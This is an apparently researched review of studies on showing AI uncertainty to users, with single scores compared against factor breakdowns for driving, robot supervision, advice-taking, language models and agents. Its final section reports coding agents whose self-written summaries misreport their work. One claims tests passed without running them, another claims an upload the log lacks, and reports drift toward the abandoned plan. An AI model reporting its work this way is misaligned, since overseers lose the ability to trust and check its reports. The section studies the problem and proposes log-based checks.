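Divided attention matters even more in an automated car, because the person behind the wheel may be reading when she has to take over. In a driving simulator study, *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) displayed the car's overall uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number while participants did a visual search task. With this single score, participants took over more safely in critical situations than without any uncertainty information, and they adjusted where they looked to the level of uncertainty. However, the display increased their workload and made them worse at the search task.

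*Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving* (2019), by the same group, tested a factor breakdown by giving several of the car's functions their own uncertainty displays. The effect on takeovers now depended on driving experience, and less experienced drivers benefited most. In interviews, participants called the extra workload a major obstacle.

The two displays were tested in separate experiments, so differences in the people or the driving situations may explain why the single score seemed to work for everyone and the breakdown only for some. Experience may explain which drivers the breakdown helped. An experienced driver who sees a foggy road can probably guess which functions will have trouble, while a beginner may need the display. If so, a breakdown is most useful to people who can't work out the factors themselves, and a test on expert operators could miss its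 benefit.

Kunze and colleagues responded to the workload problem by looking for displays that take less effort to read. They tested 11 visual variables, such as colour and movement, with 46 people for a display that overlays uncertainty on the driver's view of the road. Hue and animation were the most suitable for showing changes in uncertainty. They then turned to peripheral displays, which a driver can notice without looking straight at them.

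Using a light in the driver's peripheral vision to reduce her workload favours a single score. She can notice from the corner of her eye that one light has turned from green to red, but she would find it hard to follow five lights that way and remember which one belongs to the brakes. She may also have only a few seconds to take over, and in that time she most needs to know that she has to. The reasons would be more useful a minute earlier, when she could still slow down or choose another lane.

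In the doughnut study, however, showing two grades hardly changed how long dispatchers took to decide. The dispatchers looked at one map at a time and only had to approve or cancel it, so their decision times are weak evidence about drivers who have a second task or supervisors who watch a whole fleet.

### Reading forty displays

A supervisor of many robots may not have time to read every factor for each one. If she oversees 40 robots that update their reports every two minutes, and she takes one second to read each value, she can read a single score for every robot in 40 seconds. Reading five grades for every robot would take 200 seconds, longer than the two minutes between updates.

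Aitken's design reduces reading time by putting a single score on top and the factors underneath. If six robots have low scores and the operator opens the breakdown only for those, she needs 40 seconds to read the scores and 5 seconds for each breakdown, or 70 seconds in total.

This works only if the top score drops whenever one of the factors gives reason for doubt. If the outcome grade is on top, the supervisor may never open the breakdown for a robot whose map doesn't show that a bridge is closed. Showing each robot's worst grade on top, as Israelsen and colleagues suggest, would catch this case but raise many more warnings. If each of the five grades is poor on 10% of trips, independently of the others, about 41% of robots have at least one poor grade. She would then have to read about 16 breakdowns every two minutes, which would take up all of her time.

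## Do people who take a model's advice use a breakdown?

A robot's operator decides whether to hand over a task, while someone who takes a model's advice usually has her own answer and decides how much to change it. For example, a house buyer may adjust her estimate of a price after seeing a computer's. Many experiments therefore record people's answers before and after the advice to measure how much it influenced each decision.

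### A score that changed choices but not accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to guess whether individuals in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. For each case they gave their own answer, saw information from an AI, and chose between their answer and the AI's. Half the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI is right about similar people. The AI was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%.

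Participants who saw the score chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the score, people switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level. The score had the same effect on participants who had to delegate the decision without seeing the AI's answer, which is close to what a robot's operator does.

However, the score did not make the final answers significantly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people found the same cases hard as the AI did. People were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, so a participant who looked only at the score would have done best to accept the AI's answer every time. To do better, she would have needed to know which of her own answers were unusually good.

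In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart instead of a score. The chart used Shapley values to show how much each of eight attributes pushed the prediction above or below $50,000. How often these people switched did not vary with the AI's confidence, and they switched about as often as people who saw only the AI's answer (p = 0.66). With nine people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a fairly large effect.

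The chart also explained the prediction rather than its uncertainty. A reader could have inferred low confidence from bars that nearly cancelled out, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that people instead checked whether the longest bar made sense. Marital status often had the longest bar and was a plausible factor, whether the AI's confidence was high or low. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about factor breakdowns of uncertainty.

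### How far people move towards the advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance by the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a buyer first values a house at $400,000, the AI's estimate is $500,000, and she settles on $450,000. Her weight of advice is 50,000/100,000, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

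In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) used this measure in two experiments on aleatoric uncertainty (random variation) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). The second is the most direct test so far of whether splitting uncertainty into these parts changes how people use advice. In both experiments, participants estimated a house's price from a few facts, such as its living space, then saw an AI's price range and could revise their estimate. Holstein and colleagues counted the midpoint of the range as the advice and excluded answers with a weight below 0 or above 1.2.

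Using the midpoint makes some weights hard to interpret. Suppose the AI gives a range of $300,000 to $700,000 and the buyer keeps her first estimate of $420,000. Her weight is 0, the same as if she had rejected the advice, although her estimate lies well inside the range.

### Naming one kind of uncertainty

In the first experiment, 80 people each valued 12 houses. The AI's ranges varied from 3% to 90% on either side of its estimate. One group read that the range came from "data uncertainty" and the other that it came from "knowledge uncertainty", the researchers' everyday terms for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

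The regression that Holstein and colleagues fitted to the answers gives these average weights:

| First estimate and AI's range | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside a range of ±10% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Outside a range of ±90% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Inside a range of ±10% | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Inside a range of ±90% | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The label alone made almost no difference (p = 0.95), and whether the first estimate fell inside the range mattered much more. As the range widened, the weight seemed to fall faster with knowledge uncertainty, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The paper's conclusion still presents it as a finding.

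Nobody in this experiment saw a range without a label, so it cannot show whether naming the source is better than leaving it out.

### One range, or a range with its two parts

The second experiment made that comparison with another 80 people, who each valued 16 homes. One group saw only the AI's price range, which expresses its total uncertainty and so works as a single score. The other saw a range and two labels, which rated data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty separately as very low, low, high or very high. Both groups received advice from the same simulated set, so the experiment fairly compared a score with a score plus a breakdown.

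The study conditions also favoured the breakdown, because participants prepared more thoroughly than most real users would. They completed a four-part tutorial, had to pass a comprehension check after each part, and could reopen the tutorial at any time.

The average weight of advice was 0.475 with the range alone and 0.446 with the breakdown, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.315). The paper's estimates of how much participants varied suggest that, with 40 people per group, the breakdown could have lowered the average by up to about 0.11 or raised it by up to about 0.05. The breakdown is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on average reliance, but it could have a moderate one.

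An average can also hide a change in which advice people follow. In an exploratory test on the cases with high or very high uncertainty, Holstein and colleagues found that people rejected the advice more often when they saw the breakdown. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.026 for high data uncertainty and 0.053 for high knowledge uncertainty, so only the first is below the usual 0.05 threshold. They interpret the extra rejections as more critical evaluation of the advice, but a person may also leave her estimate unchanged because it was already inside the AI's range. A new experiment is needed to confirm the finding.

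Among people who saw the breakdown, the average weight fell from 0.88 when both labels were "very low" to 0.18 when both were "very high". The price range also widened as the labels got worse, which weakens the evidence that people used the labels. They could have responded to the width alone, as the other group had to.

The labels also didn't show how much of each kind of uncertainty there was. "Very high" meant that a kind of uncertainty was in the top quarter of its own values across the simulated homes. In a real system, knowledge uncertainty could be "very high" in this sense and still make up a small part of the range. The two sets of labels were comparable in the simulation because it drew both kinds from the same distribution, but a reader could not know this from the labels alone.

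Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how much people relied on the advice, not whether people relied on it when they should. They knew the true prices and paid a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants, so they could presumably compare the two groups' accuracy using their existing data.

### Should people treat both kinds alike?

Participants with the breakdown reduced their reliance about equally for both kinds of uncertainty. But if the buyer can't predict the random variation any better than the AI can, the two kinds should affect the weight of advice differently, even though either can widen the range.

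Suppose a house has a typical price for its size and location, and the actual price varies randomly around it, for instance because of who happens to bid. Both the buyer and the AI try to estimate the typical price, and their errors are independent. The best weight on the AI's estimate is then

(buyer's error)² / ((buyer's error)² + (AI's error)²)

where each error is the standard deviation of that estimate around the typical price. The random variation does not appear in the formula, because it affects both estimates equally. If the buyer's error is $60,000, the best weights are:

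| Random variation in price | AI's error from lack of knowledge | AI's total error | Best weight on the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | $36,000 | 0.8 |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $104,000 | 0.8 |
| $20,000 | $60,000 | $63,000 | 0.5 |

The advice in the second row has the largest total error but should get as much weight as the advice in the first row. A buyer who saw only the total would probably give it the least weight. A breakdown can therefore improve her decision even though she has no model to repair. This argument fails if she knows something about the random part of the error, for example that two rich families both want the house.

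In the first experiment, treating the two kinds alike was correct because the label carried no information about the AI's error. Holstein and colleagues simulated that error by moving the midpoint away from the true price by 0.75 times the stated uncertainty, whichever label the participant saw.

In the second experiment, the midpoint's error was a random amount plus a term that grew with knowledge uncertainty. Data uncertainty widened the range but did not make the midpoint less accurate. The labels therefore contained useful information that the range did not, and an ideal participant would have given the advice less weight only when knowledge uncertainty was high.

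Participants did not do this. When their first estimate was outside the range, they gave the advice 0.27 less weight if data uncertainty was "very high" rather than "very low", and 0.24 less for the same difference in knowledge uncertainty. High data uncertainty was no reason to distrust the midpoint, so the additional rejections may well have made their estimates worse. This is hard to confirm without data on their accuracy, and participants got no feedback that could have taught them how the simulation worked.

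### An experiment in which noise reduced reliance more

Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, did find a difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with a prediction without uncertainty information, and aleatoric uncertainty reduced it more.

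Their summary of the experiment doesn't mention a group that saw a combined score, so the result is evidence that people can respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty, but not that showing them separately works better than showing the total.

*Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025) appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment, with the same task and number of participants. It reports that high uncertainty of either kind lowered trust, while low uncertainty raised it compared with the AI's prediction alone. This suggests the effect depends heavily on how much uncertainty the display shows, as it did in both experiments by Holstein and colleagues.

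Several things could explain why only Asrzad and colleagues found a clear difference. They had three times as many participants as either house-price experiment, so they could detect smaller effects. People may also think about insurance costs differently from house prices. A medical bill can depend on an accident nobody could predict, so people may see little point in following a precise forecast. The wording may matter too, because readers could take "data uncertainty" to mean either unpredictable outcomes or faulty data, and they have more reason to distrust an AI with faulty data.

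The difference could also come from the amounts of uncertainty shown. If the examples of aleatoric uncertainty had wider ranges, people would reduce their reliance more even if they ignored the source. An experiment can rule this out by showing the same range with each label, as the first house-price experiment did. In that experiment, the trend was in the opposite direction, with knowledge uncertainty reducing reliance more, but it was not significant.

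If participants knew no more about random medical costs than the AI did, reacting more strongly to aleatoric uncertainty would also be a mistake by the formula above. So Asrzad and colleagues' finding does not by itself show that the breakdown helped people make better predictions.

### Reasons for uncertainty in plain words

A verbal explanation can name more specific factors than "data" and "knowledge". *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 208 people who used an AI to check factual claims. For each of eight claims, people saw the AI's verdict and a certainty score, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

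One group saw only the verdict and the score. A second group also read which passages in the documents had raised or lowered the AI's certainty, for example because two passages contradicted each other. The third group read reasons for the verdict instead. Comparing the groups tests the effect of adding a breakdown in words to the score, and whether any explanation of similar length would work as well.

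| What people saw | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Score and reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |
| Score and reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |

The last column shows how well people distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. The group that read about uncertainty did best, but only by two points, and the type of explanation had no significant effect on reliance for either right or wrong verdicts. It did not affect people's trust either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis with more results from what appears to be the same experiment, reports that the type of explanation also did not affect people's confidence in their decisions. Average confidence in the three groups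 was between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale.

The choice of claims made it hard for the uncertainty explanations to help. Warren and colleagues selected claims so that the AI was wrong as often at high certainty as at low certainty. This let them study the effects of certainty and correctness separately, but the score then did not indicate whether the verdict was right. People still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 46.5% of the others. Explaining such a score can help only if it leads people to notice something in the documents.

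The scores were also hard to interpret. In one example, the AI judged a claim false with a certainty of 31%. Warren and colleagues had calculated the certainty from entropy, so it was not the probability of the verdict being right, which is what a reader would expect. If it were, the claim would be more likely true than false.

The explanations did change how much people read. In the group with only the score, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% in the group that read about uncertainty. Since the two groups did about equally well, the explanation may have saved some people work. But some people found the explanation contradictory and confusing, perhaps because it could list reasons for both higher and lower certainty.

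*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* describes a study in which five medical experts classified images of blood cells. With only an uncertainty score, they agreed with 12 of the 30 wrong predictions they saw. They then saw the sources of the model's uncertainty. When the model was confident but wrong, this made some experts more confident and others less. Those who became more confident said that the model's sources of uncertainty matched their own, so a breakdown can reassure people even when the prediction is wrong. With five experts, the study can suggest this problem but not show how common it is.

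### Explaining confidence with counterfactuals

In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that show how a different input would have changed the model's confidence. In one example, a model predicted that a service worker earned less than $50,000, with a confidence score of 57.8%. The explanation showed that, with all other details unchanged, the score would have been 42.1% for a skilled specialist and 30.1% for a manager. Some participants saw such examples in a table and others saw a graph.

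The 57.8% was the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers, so the predicted answer had a probability of 78.9%. A reader who took 57.8% as the probability that the answer was right would have underestimated the model's probability by 21 percentage points.

The study involved 180 people, half of whom worked with predictions of income and half with predictions of whether an employee would leave a company. Each half had 30 people in a table group, 30 in a graph group and 30 in a control group. The control groups saw the model's prediction but not its confidence or an explanation.

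Le and colleagues measured understanding by asking participants which of three people the model would be most confident about. Both kinds of explanation improved the answers (p < 0.005 for both sets of predictions). But participants with an explanation could often look up the answer. If the three people differed only in occupation, for example, the table already listed a score for each occupation. For correct answers about such categories, between 89% and 100% of the reasons people gave described matching the question to a listed case. A control group that saw plain confidence scores for a few similar people might have done just as well.

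People who looked for a trend sometimes saw one that did not exist. In the employee data, numbers stood for categories such as job levels, and many participants assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily with the number. That assumption accounted for 39 of the table group's 41 errors on categories. With continuous quantities such as daily pay, some people refused to extend a real trend beyond the values shown.

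Participants also reported more trust when they saw explanations. All groups saw predictions from the same model, and the experiment did not test whether the extra trust was justified or measure decisions based on the predictions. *Explaining the Uncertainty in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Le, 2023), a summary of Le's doctoral work, lists studies of decisions and of aleatoric versus epistemic uncertainty as future work.

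Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) later measured people's decisions with another kind of explanation. In *Towards the New XAI*, participants judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's recommendation and how strongly each feature of the house supported it. Another saw only the evidence. A third saw the evidence for and against all three price classes, also without a recommendation.

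The third group made more accurate decisions than the other two. Compared with the first group, it followed wrong predictions less often but rejected correct ones slightly more often. Unlike a single score, a list of evidence also lets people correct the model. Le and colleagues give the example of a clinician who sees that a model based part of a skin diagnosis on dense hair, and can ignore that part.

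However, the evidence explained the price class rather than the model's confidence. Each feature's contribution was also measured as a logarithm, and these can be added up and converted into a probability for each class. No group saw only the three probabilities, so the third group may have done better because it could compare all three classes, which a short list of scores would also have allowed.

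### Why the effects are so weak

A breakdown takes effort to read. Zhang and colleagues mention information overload as one possible reason their chart had no clear effect, and Holstein and colleagues left out questions about confidence because their task was already demanding. But neither team showed that overload caused the weak result. An experiment could test this by giving some participants unlimited time and others only a few seconds. If overload is the problem, the breakdown should help more when people have time.

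People may also understand the parts and still combine them into one impression of "uncertain". The second house-price experiment fits this explanation, because its participants passed comprehension checks but still reacted about equally to both kinds of uncertainty. A display could combine the parts for them. It could say "prices of such houses vary a lot, but the AI has plenty of data on this market" instead of "high data uncertainty, low knowledge uncertainty", or it could recommend how much weight to give the AI's estimate. A recommended weight would again be a single score, though a more useful one than the width of the range.

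Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to one's first estimate. Most of these experiments asked for a first answer, which probably strengthened anchoring. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI recommendation. Each additional point of confidence cut the odds of switching by 42%, which would lower a 50% chance to 37%. Explanations did not overcome this problem. Accuracy was 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, although the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

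Anchoring should weaken the effect of both a single score and a breakdown. It can make a difference between them harder to detect, but it can't easily explain why one should be better. In the house-price experiments, anchoring is also hard to distinguish from sensible agreement, since people had less reason to change an estimate that was already inside the AI's range. Experimenters could avoid this problem by not asking for a first estimate. They could then no longer calculate the weight of advice, but they could compare the accuracy of the final answers, which matters more.

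The most convincing explanation is that participants could do little with the named factors. They could move towards or away from the advice, and the fact-checkers could ask for more research whatever the cause of the uncertainty. In the earlier dirty-lens example, the breakdown was valuable because cleaning the lens helped with only one of the two causes. The best-weight formula gives people a way to use the breakdown without any such action, but it is far from obvious, so few participants are likely to have worked it out.

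A house-price experiment could add an action that helps with only one kind of uncertainty, such as paying for a local agent's opinion. The opinion would be useful if the AI had seen few similar houses, but not if the price depended on who happened to bid. The AI's range could be equally wide in both cases, so participants who saw only the range would have to guess when to pay, while those who saw a breakdown could pay only when the opinion was likely to help.

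## What changes when the system is a language model or a software agent?

A delivery either succeeds or fails, so a score of 70% has a clear meaning. But a language model's answer may contain ten claims, some right and some wrong. A *software agent*, here a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, may take dozens of steps to finish a task.

A single score can summarize an answer that makes several claims, but it doesn't show which claims are likely to be wrong. For example, two answers might each make ten claims whose errors are independent. In the first, every claim has a 95% chance of being right. In the second, nine claims are certain and the tenth has a 60% chance. Both answers have about a 60% chance of being entirely right. A reader with time to check and correct one claim can raise this to 63% for the first answer by checking any of them. She can raise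 it to 100% for the second, but only if she knows which claim is uncertain.

A breakdown *by place* gives each word, sentence or step its own score, which shows the user where the uncertainty is. A breakdown *by cause* gives a reason for the uncertainty, such as an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or conflicting sources, which helps her decide what to do next. For example, she can rephrase an ambiguous question, but rephrasing won't supply a fact that the model never learned.

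### One score, or a score for every step or word

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared a single score with two breakdowns by place. In the experiment, 192 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers from the language model GPT-4o-mini. The researchers had prepared these answers in advance, and half were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

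One group of 48 people saw no uncertainty information. Three more groups of 48 saw the same answers with different displays:

- One score: the model stated a percentage for its whole answer, which appeared as a bar.
- Scores per step: the model split its answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, and gave each a percentage. Participants saw a diagram of the claim and the arguments.
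- Scores per word: the display coloured a word darker red the less likely the model had been to generate it. Models generate some words in pieces, so the display averaged the logarithms of the pieces' probabilities. A word in two pieces with probabilities of 90% and 40% would count as 60% likely, or 40% uncertain.

| | No uncertainty information | One score | Scores per step | Scores per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
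| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Showing a score for each word significantly raised agreement with the AI, but by about the same amount whether the AI was right (5.9 points) or wrong (5.6 points). Half the AI's answers were wrong, so the two effects cancelled out and accuracy stayed the same. One possible reason is that text with few coloured words looks reassuring. A word may also be marked as doubtful only because a synonym would fit equally well.

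Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. It was about 3 points higher with either breakdown than with the single score, but with 384 answers per group, a difference would have to be about 7 points to be statistically significant.

People who saw a score for each step checked less than people who saw no uncertainty information. They clicked links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported using links less often than people who saw the single score. The size of the effect on clicks is uncertain because the paper also lists this group's click rates as 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which can't average to 31.8%.

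Checking less would be an advantage if it saved time without reducing accuracy, but the groups did not differ significantly in how long they took. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the per-step scores as a substitute for checking elsewhere. That is risky when the same model produces both the scores and the answer.

The study compared three designs rather than three levels of detail, because the method of estimating uncertainty and the display changed along with the level. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since each level needs its own method. But the diagram also rearranged the answer into arguments for and against, which might reduce checking even without percentages. One participant saw no need to check because the tool had summarised "all key information". Another group shown the same diagram without scores would have separated the effect of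 the layout from the effect of the scores.

The researchers also report no correction for multiple tests in their main analysis. With about ten outcomes and three displays each compared with the control group, one or two significant differences would be expected by chance. The researchers deliberately left the scores uncalibrated, as scores often are in current systems. If the scores hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, no way of displaying them can help people much.

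### Finding out why an answer is uncertain

In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) estimate three causes of uncertainty separately. For each cause, they collect five answers while varying one thing, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all five answers agree.

| Cause | What they vary | Possible remedy |
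| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous question | Its wording, with five paraphrases | Ask the user what she means |
| Missing knowledge | The model, with five slightly different retrained copies | Look the answer up |
| Randomness in generating text | The random choices, with five repeated answers | Change the sampling settings |

The three values do not add up to a total, because the same problem can raise two of them. An ambiguous question, for instance, can also make repeated answers vary.

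Taparia and colleagues tested whether each value predicts wrong answers by calculating how often a wrong answer gets a higher value than a right one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions and model | Ambiguous question | Missing knowledge | Randomness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia, Llama 3 (8B) | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Trivia, Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| School mathematics, Llama 3 (8B) | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
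| School mathematics, Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The estimate of missing knowledge was useless on trivia, where missing knowledge should matter most. This is probably because the five copies came from one model and lack the same facts, so they give the same wrong answer. Ensembles of other networks have the same weakness.

The first column also has a problem, because the method measures sensitivity to wording, which is not quite the same as ambiguity. For example, a question about an actor's "first movie" may leave it unclear whether an uncredited appearance counts. Every faithful paraphrase keeps this ambiguity, but the model may interpret all five in the same way.

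Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, use a second model to classify why a model's ten answers to the same question differ. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. Both answers are correct for part of 1920, so the second model attributes the disagreement to ambiguity in the question. In other cases it attributes the disagreement to missing knowledge, or to both causes, and tries to identify the missing fact.

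They tested the labels by clarifying the questions. Disagreement between answers fell greatly where the label was "question ambiguity" and hardly changed where it was "knowledge gaps". This resembles the test proposed earlier for the dirty lens, in which an experimenter cleans the lens regardless of which cause the display names and compares the results. It is better evidence than most breakdowns have, although answers can agree more without becoming more accurate.

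Models are less reliable at naming the cause of their uncertainty in general. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that language models of the time had serious difficulty telling whether their uncertainty came from missing documents, their own limited ability or an ambiguous question.

### Explaining conflicts between sources

A third approach looks for disagreement in the documents a model has read. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) develops it for a model that judges a claim from two or more documents. The method, CLUE, is unrelated to the counterfactual method of the same name.

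1. Calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities for the possible verdicts.
2. Use the model's attention weights, which set how strongly it links one word to another, to find the pairs of passages that mattered most for the verdict.
3. Have a language model label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. Give the three most important pairs to the fact-checking model and ask it to explain how they affect its certainty.

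Warren and colleagues used this method to produce the explanations of uncertainty in their fact-checking experiment. The explanations had no significant effect on reliance, but participants who saw reasons for the uncertainty reported using them in 59% of their decisions, almost as often as the documents (65%). These participants also opened fewer documents, so the breakdown partly replaced checking without a clear change in the quality of their decisions, as in the medical experiment.

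The explanations may not have been faithful enough to help. Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the texts, then checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that had changed the model's uncertainty most. With the same language model and collection of claims that Warren and colleagues used, the correlation between a word's effect on uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned it was 0.09 to 0.10, depending on the version of the method. Explanations from a simple prompt did worse, at −0.08, but a correlation of 0.1 still accounts for only 1% of the variation. When an explanation left out the selected passages, Warren and colleagues edited it, so their explanations may have been somewhat more complete.

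Sun and colleagues report that readers preferred their explanations, but the results were close to chance. Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims. Two of the three came from the new method, so a random ranking would have put one of those two first 67% of the time. In the study, one of them came first 68% of the time for overall quality and 73% of the time for helpfulness.

The method also covers only conflicts and agreements between texts. If neither document addresses the claim, or the model lacks the knowledge to understand the documents, the explanation will still be about the passages provided.

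### Uncertainty that carries over from step to step

Agents add causes that a single answer doesn't have. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, distinguish five sources, each with its own remedies. For an agent that books a trip, they might look like this:

| Source | Example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous request | "Next Friday" could mean two dates | Ask the user |
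| Missing knowledge | The model doesn't know the visa rules | Look them up or hand over |
| Tools and surroundings | Two websites show different departure times | Repeat the query or check a third source |
| Earlier steps | The agent misread the date at the start | Go back and plan again |
| Other agents | Two agents agree because they share an error | Weigh their claims and keep dissenting views |

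Uncertainty from earlier steps makes it hard to combine the scores for individual steps into a score for the whole task. Suppose the agent can't tell which of two dates the user meant, so its flight and hotel bookings each have a 50% chance of being right. Multiplying the scores gives 25% for the whole trip. If the agent picks one date and uses it for both bookings, the true chance is 50%. If it uses one date for the flight and the other for the hotel, the trip is certain to fail. Both step scores are perfectly calibrated in either case. Lin and colleagues prove the general point with a similar example based on a coin toss.

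Multiplication also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but many agents can detect a failed step and try again. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes other rules, such as adding up the uncertainties or taking the lowest confidence of any step. None of these rules accounts for whether the two bookings depend on the same guess, which is what matters in the travel example.

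A designer can skip the combination and, after each step, estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues checked such estimates for four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task, so designers should check calibration separately for early and late steps. *Last Step Matters* (2026) concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long tasks. If that holds generally, per-step scores won't help a user stop a task early when it is going to fail.

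Other methods attribute uncertainty to particular steps or inputs. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) describes several:

- SAUP weights each step's uncertainty according to the situation before passing it on.
- UProp separates the uncertainty of the current decision from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. In the travel example, it should attribute the doubt about the hotel to the date.
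- Suri and colleagues estimate uncertainty about each detail an agent has to enter into a tool, such as a date or a destination, and use it to decide when to ask the user.

The same paper summarises a study by Xuan and colleagues, which found that tools for gathering evidence made agents overconfident, while tools for verifying results could reduce that overconfidence. A breakdown by tool could therefore warn a user that an agent has searched a lot but verified little.

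The third method is the most promising for users because it turns the breakdown into a question they can answer, so they don't have to read a list of grades. But researchers still need to test whether users of agents that ask such questions make better decisions than users who see a single score.

### When the agent writes the report itself

Most users learn what an agent did from a summary that the agent wrote. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with automatic logs from a collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. On average, a summary mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. A language model given only the summary could reconstruct little of the log, with a median score of 0.14, where 1 is perfect.

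Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so such a report could cover at most 7% of the actions. Even a perfect list of four actions would score only 0.13 on the reconstruction test. A user would not want a report with 59 entries, so it matters more which actions the agent leaves out and whether its claims are true.

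Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report resembled the plan and the less it resembled the agent's actual work (a correlation of 0.55). The measure itself produces part of this pattern. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, so the measure can't show drift towards the plan. But when agents had departed furthest from their plans, the typical report resembled the plan more than the log, and the measure doesn't guarantee that result.

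The clearest problem is with claims about outcomes, which made up 32% of all claims. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. A person who checked 99 claims that were hard to match automatically found support for only 36. These were the difficult cases, so the error rate for all claims is probably lower.

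An agent that writes its own breakdown of uncertainty could make the same mistakes. For example, it might grade "testing" as low risk because testing was in the plan. This is a plausible risk rather than a finding, because the study looked at reports of actions, not of uncertainty. A short report is also a weak warning sign. Reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

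A safer design would take the factors from the agent's log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking every claimed outcome for which the log contains no verifying action. A developer can check a factor such as "Tests pass: no test run found" in seconds, and it doesn't depend on the agent's assessment of its own work.

Better information may not lead to better decisions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who found that people had trouble verifying an agent's work from a basic list of its actions. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.
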